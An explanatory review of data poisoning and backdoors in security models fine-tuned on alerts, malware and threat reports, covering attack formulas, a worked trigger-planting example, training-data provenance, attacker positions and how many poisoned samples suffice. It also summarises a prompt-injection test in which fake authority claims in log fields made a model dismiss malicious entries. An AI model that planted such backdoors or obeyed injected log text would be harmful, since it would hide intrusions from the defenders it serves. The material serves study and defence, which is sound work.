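# Data poisoning and backdoors in models fine-tuned on cybersecurity data

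## Data poisoning, backdoors and how security models are fine-tuned

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model later behaves. It can create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker chose. Both matter in cybersecurity because much of the data that security models learn from, such as alerts, malware samples, exploit code and reports on attackers, comes from attackers or passes through places they can write to.

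*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical team that guards critical infrastructure. About nine in ten of the team's alerts need no investigation, so it uses a language model to sort them, and a trial of some months goes well. The team then switches to a fine-tuned version of the same model that scores higher on a security benchmark. Whoever fine-tuned that version trained it to call every alert from one particular user benign. An attacker working under that user's name now goes undetected, and the benchmark score does not reveal the problem. Karlsen and Eilertsen did train two small models that dismissed alerts in this way.

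### How a security model gets its training

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on pairs of inputs and correct answers. For each pair, the model computes a probability for the correct answer. The loss, usually the negative logarithm of that probability, is large when the probability is low. Gradient descent then changes every adjustable weight slightly to lower the loss, and training often goes through the dataset several times. In a triage model, the answer can be a single token that means benign or malicious. Karlsen and Eilertsen computed their loss on that token alone, so every change to the weights depended on the label.

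Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computation, so many teams instead train an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen base model. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million entries, two thin matrices of width 8 have about 65,000 entries in total. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) count adapters as fine-tuning because they also change how the model computes its answers, and note that people now routinely share adapters openly. A backdoored adapter can therefore reach a user whose own training data are clean.

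Security teams use such models for several tasks. In alert triage, models pick out the records from intrusion-detection or endpoint software that deserve an analyst's time. In malware detection, they classify programs as harmful or safe. Older malware detectors are not language models. They use measured features of a file, such as the functions it imports, and their owners retrain them as new malware appears. Other models extract names, techniques and indicators from threat reports, which are written accounts of attackers, malware or vulnerabilities. Some models look for vulnerable code, or write and repair code. Depending on the task, an attacker may gain a missed intrusion, a harmful file that passes as safe, a false attribution or a code flaw that goes unflagged.

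An attacker can poison a model without controlling the training run. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates data poisoning, where the victim uses their own procedure to train a model on corrupted data, from model poisoning, where the attacker alters the training procedure and hands over the finished model. The team in the opening case downloaded its model, so the model's maker could have done either. A team that trains its own model can inspect the training examples, while a team that downloads one may have only the weights to inspect.

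### The attacker's objective

Write x for an input, y for its correct answer, and p(y | x, θ) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that answer. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, set out the attack in these terms. There is a clean set C of pairs (x, y). The attacker chooses a trigger t, a function g(x, t) that puts the trigger into an input, and an answer y* that the model should give when it sees the trigger. From these the attacker builds a poisoned set P of pairs (g(x, t), y*). Training on both together gives the weights

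θ̂ = argmin over θ of − Σ log p(y | x, θ), with the sum over all pairs in C ∪ P.

This is the ordinary training formula with extra terms in the sum. The attack succeeds if the resulting model still answers x with y and answers g(x, t) with y*. The trigger can be a word, but Iwahana and colleagues also use a literary style and a type of sentence structure. In a security corpus, it could also be a user name, a code pattern or a property of a file.

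*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) divides the objective into a loss that preserves clean behaviour and a loss that enforces the triggered behaviour, with a factor λ that sets the strength of the backdoor. An attacker who trains the model can choose λ, but the influence of one who can only add examples to somebody else's data depends on how many they add. In their main experiments, Iwahana and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones.

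### Why training picks up a rare feature

A few examples can teach a model something lasting even when thousands of others outnumber them, and a very small classifier shows why.

Suppose a team has 2,000 clean alerts, half of which mention a suspicious tool. Of the 1,000 that mention it, 900 are malicious and 100 are benign, perhaps because administrators use the tool too. Of the other 1,000, 900 are benign and 100 malicious. An attacker adds 10 alerts that mention the tool, carry a certain user name, and bear the label "benign". No clean alert carries the name. The classifier computes a score

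z = b + a × (tool present) + m × (name present)

and turns it into a probability of "benign", 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). All three weights start at zero, so every alert begins at 50 per cent.

At each step, gradient descent moves a weight in proportion to a sum over the alerts that have the feature. Each alert contributes its label (1 for benign, 0 for malicious) minus the model's current probability that the alert is benign. At the start this sum is −395 for the tool and +5 for the name, so the model learns about the tool first. Without the poison, the weights would settle at b = 2.2 and a = −4.4, which gives an alert with the tool a 10 per cent chance of being benign. At these weights the sum over the clean alerts with the tool is zero, because the 100 benign ones contribute +0.9 each and the 900 malicious ones contribute −0.1 each.

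The 10 poisoned alerts are not in balance. The model gives each of them 10 per cent where the label demands 100, so together they push upwards with a force of 9. They push on the tool's weight as well, but as soon as that weight moves, a thousand clean alerts push it back. Nothing pushes back on the name. With the other two weights held at their clean values, its weight grows like this:

| Weight of the name (m) | Probability of "benign" for a poisoned alert | Remaining push on m |
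|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 2.2 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 4.4 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 6.8 | 99% | 0.1 |

Once the name's weight accounts for the labels on the poisoned alerts, those alerts stop affecting the other weights, which return to the values that the clean alerts alone would produce. The classifier is right on 1,800 of the 2,000 clean alerts, the same as without the attack, but it now dismisses any alert that contains the name. The name's rarity helped the attacker, because a few hundred correctly labelled malicious alerts containing it would have pushed its weight back down.

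Networks with many layers can also learn a detector for the trigger as they train. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work out the difference this makes exactly for a single artificial neuron. Let π be the fraction of one class that the attacker poisons and α the strength of the trigger. In a linear model like the one above, the weight on the trigger grows with πα and the trigger shifts the input by α, so the attack's effect scales as πα². If the neuron can also learn a squared feature that lines up with the trigger, the effect scales as πα⁴. To get the same effect with a hundredth of the poison, the attacker then needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong, compared with 10 times for the linear model. In both cases the loss of clean accuracy is of order π², which is close to zero when π is small. The analysis assumes that the feature already lines up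 with the trigger; when they trained the whole neuron by gradient descent, the overlap was between 60 and 95 per cent of the maximum. They tested the analysis mostly on artificial data with the statistics of image collections, so it explains a mechanism but gives no estimate for a language model that reads alerts.

Experiments on real image models support the same conclusion. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10 per cent of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with nine different attacks. In all nine, the training loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and in six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. In the alert example, the model learned the tool before the trigger because that one clean feature settled most cases and poison was scarce. The order is reversed here because no single patch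 of pixels identifies a cat, and a trigger in a tenth of the images is the easiest pattern to learn. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes the later stage, in which a simple part of a network fits the trigger and the falling loss leaves the deeper part with little gradient. Without intervention, the deeper part eventually memorises the trigger too.

Poisoning does not always create a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports a range of training settings in which models were both accurate on clean data and robust to backdoor poisoning. The small classifier also has such a range. Adding 2(a² + m²), a common kind of penalty on large weights, to its total loss limits the name's weight to about 1.5. A poisoned alert then scores only 39 per cent benign, so the attack fails, while the tool's weight changes only from −4.4 to −4.0. But forty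 poisoned alerts instead of ten would overcome the same penalty, and the team does not know how many there are.

A harder problem is that the name might belong to a tester whose alerts really are all harmless, which would produce the same numbers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, without assumptions about how the data should look, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. The paper therefore assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) gives that assumption some support for images. Patterns covering 1 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image were highly predictive in backdoored models, while patterns of the same size from a normally trained model had almost no predictive power. It is less clear whether the assumption holds for security data, since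 a file hash or host name can be rare, decisive and legitimate.

### Attack success rate, clean accuracy and poisoning rate

Three measures recur throughout the research, and Fendley and colleagues define them formally.

- The attack success rate is the number of triggered or targeted test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, divided by the number of such inputs.
- Clean accuracy is the number of ordinary test inputs that the model handles correctly, divided by the number of ordinary inputs. For tasks such as summarising a report, where "correct" has no simple meaning, researchers substitute another quality score.
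- The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned training examples divided by the number of all training examples. In the alert example it is 10 / 2,010, or about 0.5 per cent.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate can both be high because they are measured on different inputs. If a triage model labels 1,920 of 2,000 ordinary alerts correctly and calls 98 of 100 triggered malicious alerts benign, its clean accuracy is 96 per cent and its attack success rate is 98 per cent. Mixing the two kinds of input in one test hardly helps to reveal the backdoor. If five of the 2,000 test alerts were malicious and contained the trigger, and the model got all five wrong, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.25 percentage points. That is less than the variation of about 0.4 points expected by chance between test samples.

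In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits but give the wrong digit whenever a small mark appeared in the corner of the image. Its average error on clean digits was 0.48 per cent, slightly better than the 0.50 per cent of a network without the backdoor, and it gave the attacker's answer on more than 99 per cent of marked digits.

An attack success rate means little without the same figure for a clean model because, as Seddik and Seddik point out, a trigger that already resembles the target class will push inputs into that class without any poisoning. The rate also depends on who or what judges success. Iwahana and colleagues studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They searched for refusals by keyword and counted every triggered request that the model did not refuse as a success. They used 99 test requests, so one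 changed answer moves their rate by about one percentage point.

### Which failures count as backdoors

Poisoning can also degrade a model on all inputs until it is useless, which is a separate category in the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). An attacker might do this by flipping labels at random, but this can require changing a large share of the data, and ordinary accuracy checks usually expose it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few items that the attacker picked in advance, such as a particular malicious program that the attacker wants a detector to call safe. The attacker adds nothing to that program later. A backdoor is more flexible because the attacker can target any input by adding the trigger to it.

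A bias is a systematic error towards some inputs or answers. It can be planted or accidental, and it needs no trigger. A triage model that underrates every alert from one vendor's software has a bias, and the cause may simply be an unbalanced training set. Fine-tuning can also shift a model's behaviour when every example is harmless. Li, Liu and colleagues found that purely benign samples can weaken a model's refusal of unsafe requests. The opening case is close to the border between a bias and a backdoor. A user name is part of the alert whether or not an attacker put it there, but an attacker who can act under that name can use it as a trigger.

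The ten poisoned alerts above had wrong labels, which an analyst reading them could have noticed. In clean-label poisoning, every label looks correct and the attacker alters only the input, for instance by adding the trigger to examples that already belong to the class the attacker wants. The model still learns to associate the trigger with that class. NIST calls this a realistic threat for malware classifiers, because attackers can submit files to shared collections while antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. Keeping labels correct is harder when the attacker alters text. Fendley and colleagues observe that inserting the single word "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning and make its original label wrong. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram and Kesidis, 2024) tests both clean-label and wrong-label poisoning, using innocuous-looking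 words or phrases as triggers in a very small fraction of the fine-tuning examples.

Two other attacks can produce similar symptoms in a language model without changing its weights. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads while it works, such as a log entry that tells it to ignore an alert. In the second attack, the attacker plants a false document where the model will find it when it searches for information before answering. Li, Liu and colleagues exclude both from their survey of fine-tuning attacks because neither changes the model's parameters, and the OECD's summary of the NIST taxonomy also lists prompt injection separately from poisoning. Removing the malicious log entry or false document makes the model answer normally again, whereas a poisoned model carries the fault into every later conversation. The same forged threat report can be used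 for the second attack and for poisoning if a team first lets its model search the report and later adds it to the training set.

### Origins

The earliest known poisoning attack, which NIST dates to 2006, targeted security software. Perdisci and colleagues fed misleading network traffic to Polygraph, a system that learned to write signatures for internet worms. Nelson and colleagues then attacked spam filters by composing spam full of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it began to block real messages. Both attacks disrupted the whole system, so its users would have noticed. *BadNets* brought a less noticeable kind of attack, the backdoor, to image models in 2017. Besides a digit classifier, Gu and colleagues built a traffic-sign detector that kept roughly its normal accuracy but mistook more than 90 per cent of stop signs for speed-limit signs when they bore a sticker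 the size of a Post-it note. Researchers soon applied the idea to text, and by 2025 Fendley and colleagues had collected 65 papers on poisoning language models.

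## Tracing where security training data comes from

To keep planted examples out of a security model, a team has to know where its training data came from and who could have changed it. A source inventory records this, with one row for each feed, database, log or download used in training. Each row lists who can write to the source, who supplies the labels or answers, how often the content changes, and who reviews it. The entries below are typical, and a team should replace them with what it learns about its own suppliers.

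| Source | Who can write to it | Who supplies the label or answer | How often it changes | Usual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware feeds | Anyone who can submit a file, including the malware's author | Mostly antivirus engines | Continuously | Automatic analysis; people see a small share |
| Vulnerability databases | Software vendors and other authorised bodies, often relying on the finder's account | The same bodies and the database's analysts | Daily | The issuing body; depth varies |
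| Vendor and open threat reports | Security companies, agencies, bloggers | The report's author | Daily | The publisher's editors, if it has any |
| Public exploit code | Anyone with an account on a code-sharing site | The uploader | Continuously | Often none |
| Honeypot logs (from decoy systems left open to attack) | Almost entirely attackers | The team's rules or analysts | Continuously | Samples |
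| Production logs | The organisation's software, its staff and outside visitors | Detection rules, then analysts | Continuously | Mainly the records that raise an alert |
| Analyst tickets | Analysts, who often paste in text from the attack | Analysts | Every shift | A senior analyst, for some tickets |
| Examples written by a model | The model and the authors of the documents it worked from | Usually the same model | Whenever the team reruns it | Another model, then people for a sample |
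| Downloaded datasets, base models and adapters | The publisher, or whoever takes over its account | The publisher | With each release | Depends on the publisher |

One row is too coarse for logs, because different parties supply different parts of a single record. A web server supplies the time of a request, but the visitor chooses the address requested and the "user agent", the text a browser uses to identify itself. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists both among the fields an attacker controls, along with the body of a request, the domain names looked up and the usernames tried at a login page. The attacker it describes has no password or access to the internal network, and only has to send traffic to a public service.

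They tested what such an attacker could do to a language model that reads the logs. In each test, they added misleading text to one of these fields in 120 synthetic malicious log entries and asked GPT-4o-mini to classify them. When the text falsely claimed to come from someone in authority, the model called 82 of the entries (68 per cent) benign. Direct orders to ignore its instructions never worked. The experiment tested prompt injection into one model and involved no training, so it is evidence about who can write to a log but does not measure how often poisoning would succeed. However, if a team stored its model's verdicts and later trained on them, those 82 entries would become training examples with wrong labels, even though the attacker never had access to the labels.

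How often a source changes matters because its content may change after one person checks it and before another downloads it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks on web data that exploit such changes. Publishers distributed some large image collections as lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on those lists had expired. For 60 dollars, the researchers could have bought enough of these domains to replace 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two well-known collections. The second attack targets the regular snapshots that dataset builders take of Wikipedia. An attacker who edits a page just before a snapshot gets the edit into the copy, even if a volunteer reverses it soon afterwards.

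Security models learn from web pages too. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to pick out security pages from a web crawl covering 2013 to 2024, and trained on about 13 million documents. They write that the reliability of such text "is not assured", so they added 28,637 documents from sources they selected. These sources included established security frameworks, but also individual authors' blogs and a public collection of attack payloads.

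### How three security datasets came together

*CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) describes a dataset of 54,928 instructions and answers. The team gathered standards, research papers, industry reports, vulnerability records and exercises from hacking competitions. They also deliberately collected phishing campaigns, malware code and known exploits, partly to study how fine-tuning on such material affects a model's safety. The first author removed irrelevant material by hand. The team then turned the rest into instructions and answers and sorted them into eight categories with the help of two chatbots.

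The first author then checked a random sample of records for accuracy, taking more from the larger categories. According to the paper, records outside the sample may be somewhat less accurate. Two language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, then rewrote prompts and answers to make them clearer and more detailed. The team reviewed another random subset after the rewriting, but no one checked the final wording of the remaining pairs.

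Random checks are good for estimating how common an error is, but they easily miss a rare one. If an attacker had written 50 of the 54,928 pairs and a reviewer read 1,000 at random, the reviewer would have a 40 per cent chance of seeing none of the 50, and would still have to recognise any that did turn up.

IBM's SecKnowledge relied more on structured databases. Levi, Allouche and colleagues (2025), in *CyberPal.AI*, first produced 152,874 instructions from eleven sources. Of these, 45,901 came from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, and 62,227 came from BRON, a graph that links ATT&CK to catalogues of vulnerabilities, software weaknesses and defences. Together they make up 71 per cent. Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, both written by members of the public, account for about 9 per cent. The rest includes 4,500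 instructions from threat reports, 9,329 from a public repository of detection rules, and 400 from the rules of IBM's own monitoring product.

BRON also contains links to Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code that is not among the eleven sources. An inventory of only the listed names would miss it, so each row needs a note of what the source itself draws on.

In a second step, language models wrote about 250,000 more instructions from some of the same documents, including the Wikipedia and Stack Exchange pages but not the threat reports. A model then checked, among other things, whether each new answer was correct and supported by the document. That check can catch invented facts, but it offers little protection against a false statement already in the document, because the document supports any answer that repeats it.

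In a later version, described in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2025) had a model expand the answers into step-by-step reasoning, with evidence from a document collection or the open web. The model proposed two search queries for each instruction, and the system kept up to two readable results per query. Experts designed the format of the answers, but search rankings helped determine which text went into them, so anyone whose page ranked well for a query could contribute.

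The most recent of the three datasets trained MiST, a family of security models from the company Dream. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026), in *MiST*, began with documents that experts had vetted:

- vulnerability records and threat reports
- catalogues of weaknesses and attack techniques
- detection rules and scripts that imitate attacks
- defensive guidance, product manuals and some Wikipedia pages

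The language model Qwen3-30B-A3B then rewrote these documents as paraphrases, textbook chapters, questions with answers, and conversations. The same model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the team discarded anything below 8. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that the model may miss the same kinds of errors when checking that it makes when writing. The models they trained were also Qwen models, so one publisher would appear in three rows of the inventory, as the supplier of the base model, the writer and the checker. Experts vetted the starting documents, but the general-purpose examples the team mixed in came from another public dataset with its own contributors.

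The MiST paper proposes treating each generated example as a derivative of its source, not as independent data. Another dataset, CTISec-Instruct-50K, shows why this matters. *Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning via Quality-Aware and Optimal Transport-Guided Data Selection* (2026) describes using a language model to turn 3,406 entries from public catalogues into the dataset's 50,000 pairs, or about 15 pairs per entry. If an attacker had altered ten entries, roughly 147 pairs would carry the alteration. The poisoning rate would stay at 0.3 per cent, but the model would see the false claim in about 15 wordings per entry. The dataset has no duplicates or badly formatted records, but that would not reveal the alteration. A team that stores the original entry's identifier with every generated pair can at least find and remove all the affected pairs once it discovers the alteration.

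Synthetic examples can also reduce an attacker's access, because no outside visitor writes the fields of an artificial log. *CyberLLM-FINDS 2025* (2026) describes a model trained on such logs, which let the team choose the range and difficulty of the attacks. The "who can write" column should then list the tool that generates the logs, and the team has to trust that tool and its maker.

### Four attacker positions

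The inventory identifies the people who could interfere. What they can change depends on their position. As in the previous section, x is an input, y is its answer, and θ is the model's weights.

A **data contributor** adds material to a source but has no other access. In a malware feed or a log, the contributor controls the input x but someone else supplies the label y, so the contributor must either plant examples for which the label they want is correct or deceive the labeller. Contributors have more influence over instruction datasets. When a model writes both the question and the answer from a threat report, the report's author influences both x and y.

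A **labeller** controls the label y but not the input x. The labeller may be an analyst, an outside contractor, an antivirus engine or a language model. A dishonest labeller cannot insert a new trigger, but can use a feature already in the data as the trigger, for instance by marking every alert from one user as benign. An outside attacker can gain the same control by taking over an analyst's account or changing a rule that assigns labels automatically.

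An **insider** works on the training process and can change x, y, the number of copies of an example, and the loss. The insider may also be able to edit the test data and the records of what changed, so a check that the insider runs and reports is weak evidence.

The **publisher of a ready-made model** controls θ before the user's training begins, and a publisher of adapters has similar control over the added weights. Li and colleagues describe an attack from this position, developed by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which the published model behaves normally until the user's fine-tuning activates a backdoor. A team that tested only the downloaded model would find nothing, so it has to repeat the tests after fine-tuning. The published experiments covered models of at most 3 billion parameters, and the attack worked much less often when the user's task conflicted with the planted behaviour.

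In their survey, Li and colleagues instead classify attackers by whether they can access the training data, the weights, a shared adapter, or only a paid service that fine-tunes a model on uploaded examples. Access to the data is the most common assumption in the research they cover. They do not separate contributors from labellers, a distinction security teams need because the person who writes a malicious file and the company that labels it are usually different parties with opposite interests.

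### Reasons to think security data are especially exposed

Attackers write a large part of some security corpora. By definition, they produce malware and the traffic that reaches a honeypot, and any visitor can write to the log fields that Pandey and Bhujang list. But the proportion depends heavily on the task. To alter most of SecKnowledge's original instructions, an attacker would have had to get a false entry past the editors of established catalogues. Even where attackers do write the data, the team training the model must select their records, and someone else often supplies the labels.

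There is also direct evidence that many models share a few sources. SecKnowledge, MiST and CTISec-Instruct-50K all draw on ATT&CK, on CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and on CWE, a list of common software weaknesses. This suggests that one altered record would affect many models. However, popular records have more readers, who may notice an error sooner. Ovadia and colleagues point out that security benchmarks often refer to the same public records as the training data. If a benchmark's answer key came from an altered record, a model would score higher for learning the alteration. They removed some overlapping records before training, but did so to keep the model from seeing test answers.

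Malicious-looking material is normal in cybersecurity training data. Malware accounts for 35 per cent of CyberLLMInstruct, and RedSage's builders turned 4,032 documents on offensive techniques into 38,870 conversations. A filter that deleted every exploit would remove much of what the model is supposed to learn. This suggests that content filters cannot separate poison from ordinary security text, but that is an inference. In the closest measurement, Pandey and Bhujang tested a keyword filter on logs at the time of use, adding it to a prompt that already instructed the model not to trust the log fields.

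- In classification, false claims of authority succeeded 15 per cent of the time without the filter and 22 per cent with it, a difference small enough to be chance.
- In summaries, text that imitated the structure of the log succeeded 75 per cent of the time without the filter and 27 per cent with it.

So a filter can help against some text even here. But neither result measures how well a filter would clean a training set, where the poison may contain no instructions.

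The argument that security datasets are small is weaker. Suryanto and colleagues compare the number of fine-tuning examples behind several security models, which ranges from 835 for PRIMUS, a collection from the company Trend Micro, through 22,000 for Lily-Cybersecurity, to more than a million for DeepHat. An organisation's own set of labelled alerts may well be small, but each project has to check this for itself. How much a small dataset matters depends on whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed number of examples or a fixed share of them.

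Frequent retraining gives attackers repeated chances to add data, although this is mostly inferred. Owners of malware detectors do retrain them as new malware appears. For language models, the full training of the smaller model in the MiST paper took about seven hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. A team could repeat that every week, but this doesn't show that teams do so. Retraining also lets teams drop a source that has turned out to be bad.

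The scarcity of expert review is a better-supported reason. Levi and colleagues at IBM describe expert knowledge in the field as scarce and costly, which is why they automated much of the design of answer formats. One author did the main review of CyberLLMInstruct. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a study of research practice, suggests that the problem is wider. It examined all 72 papers the team could identify on language models and security at leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and then settled their differences.

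They looked for models whose builders had collected training data from the internet without any strategy for verifying its integrity and safety. Three papers clearly had this problem and another 17 probably did, but none of the 20 discussed it. Ten papers trained a model on text from other language models, and none of them discussed the risks. Fifteen papers used, or probably used, unvalidated labels from language models in at least part of their work, but nine of those mentioned the problem.

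Evertz and colleagues counted missing precautions and did not search the datasets for poison. The reviewers relied on their own judgement to identify the 17 probable cases, because the papers contained no explicit evidence. The sample includes research on attacking language models as well as on using them for defence. Still, when a paper doesn't mention vetting, a later user of the dataset has nothing to enter in the review column, and the safe assumption is that nobody checked.

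### Private and curated telemetry

Some organisations train only on telemetry, the logs and measurements from their own systems, labelled by their own analysts. They are the strongest counterexample to the view that all security data is easy to poison. In their survey, Li and colleagues doubt that an attacker can usually write directly to a victim's fine-tuning set, because developers "typically use strictly curated private data". They say this while discussing privacy attacks and give no figures. Elsewhere in the survey, they say that organisations typically depend on crowdsourcing or open-source communities for instruction data. Both descriptions may be right for different kinds of project.

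Private collection removes several rows from the inventory. A bank that trains a triage model on its own tickets does not rely on anonymous uploaders or a public encyclopaedia. An outsider does not know which alerts the bank will select, cannot set their labels, and may never learn whether the attack worked. Planting wrong labels would normally require an insider or a compromised analyst account.

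The outsider can still write to some of the fields. For example, an attacker could send a public service many harmless requests that share an unusual feature. If these requests reach the training set, an analyst may correctly label them benign, and the model may learn to treat the feature as a sign of safety. This would be clean-label poisoning, so reviewing the labels would not reveal it. Its success would depend on how many of the requests the team selected and how rare the feature was elsewhere, as with the user name in the earlier alert example. A team can limit the risk by removing fields the model does not need or by capping the number of training examples from any one outside source.

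Ovadia and colleagues observe that organisations with sensitive data often have to run models on their own premises rather than send the data to an outside service. Few of them can train a large language model from scratch, so they download one. Even if the bank's tickets are all genuine, its starting weights and any adapter it adds come from a publisher whose training data the bank has never seen.

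## Estimating how many poisoned examples are enough

A team that knows who can write to its training data still has to estimate how many poisoned examples would do harm. If an attacker needs to poison 1 per cent of the examples, they must plant 10 in a dataset of 1,000 and 1,000 in a dataset of 100,000, so collecting more clean data makes the attack harder. If they need 250 examples whatever the dataset's size, more clean data gives no protection, and each new source is one more place to plant them. Researchers studying the poisoning of pretraining data used to assume that an attacker needed a fixed percentage. Since 2025 the evidence has favoured a fixed number, at least for simple behaviours.

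### Models trained from scratch

The main evidence comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their standard amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every combination with three random seeds, which fix a run's random choices.

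Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to train a model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, meaning how unpredictable the text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size finished training with a rise above 200.

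The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens. Those tokens made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter model. The result was the same for both, although the poisoning rate was more than twenty times lower for the larger model.

In a second test, the behaviour was switching from English to German after the trigger. Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained model, Pythia-6.9B, with poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more of them when many were in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, but they did not test this directly.

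### Counts in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to security teams. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Each dataset contained ordinary instructions, poisoned examples (a harmful request, the trigger and a harmful answer), and an equal number of refusals to harmful requests without the trigger. They trained for one pass through the data and reported the median of five runs.

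Attack success rose with the number of poisoned examples and barely changed as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96 per cent of triggered harmful requests and refused every untriggered one. It also refused 93 per cent of requests that ended in a similar but incorrect trigger.

The researchers fitted a formula to these runs. With n examples in total and k poisoned ones, the attack success rate is roughly

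0.86 × n^(−0.86^k).

By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for 80 per cent success in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, which is a hundred times larger. The formula is more useful for comparing dataset sizes than for predicting exact counts. A similar formula for GPT-3.5-turbo gives about 32 examples for 80 per cent success in a dataset of 1,000, but the attack needed more in the actual runs.

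Those runs used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the switch to German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples each time. Ninety examples are 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 per cent of the largest. Making GPT-3.5-turbo comply with harmful requests took more poisoned examples than it did with Llama, and the researchers could not tell why because OpenAI does not publish the service's training settings.

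The count also depended on how training went:

- **Order.** Poison spread evenly through the data worked best. When it all came at the end, 100 examples were enough but 20 were not. When it all came at the start, later clean training mostly wore the backdoor away. Oddly, 20 examples at the start still had more effect than 20 at the end, and the researchers have no good explanation.
- **Learning rate**, the setting for how far each step moves the weights. In the German test with 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the service's learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1. If the rate shrank steadily during a Llama run, poison at the end had little effect because the weights were hardly moving by then.
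- **Later clean training.** After 100,000 further clean examples, the Llama backdoor had almost vanished, however much poison the model had seen. With GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut success to below 30 per cent. But those examples countered the planted behaviour directly, and a team that doesn't know what the attacker planted could not write them.

### A threshold near 50

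Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, used a similar design with poison that looks harmless. They added a one-word trigger to harmful prompts and gave "Sure" as the whole answer, so the training set contained no harmful answers. They put between 5 and 250 of these examples into datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The share of triggered replies that began with "Sure" climbed to nearly 100 per cent between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. Many of these replies went on to give harmful content. The smaller model's attack success rate levelled off at around 80 per cent above about 50 poisoned examples, compared with less than 15 per cent without the trigger. Dataset size and model size had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

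GPT-3.5-turbo learned to reply "Sure" at about the same count but wrote nothing after it, so its attack success rate stayed near zero. Whether fifty examples were enough therefore depends on which behaviour one measures. When Tan and colleagues used only benign prompts in training, it took about 150 examples to produce "Sure" reliably. Even then, the small Llama model gave harmful answers to only about 20 per cent of triggered harmful prompts.

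These results agree well with those of Souly and colleagues, but the two studies are not fully independent. Both used Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned for one pass at the same learning rate, with one refusal for every poisoned example. A team that trains differently has less reason to expect a threshold near 50.

### Larger models

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, varied the model while keeping the dataset the same size. They fine-tuned 24 openly available models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples. At most 2 per cent of the examples, or 100, were poisoned, and they trained the models on each one five times. Larger models picked up harmful behaviour faster and from less poison, except in Google's Gemma-2 family, which probably showed the opposite trend. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest studying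 Gemma-2 for clues to protecting large models.

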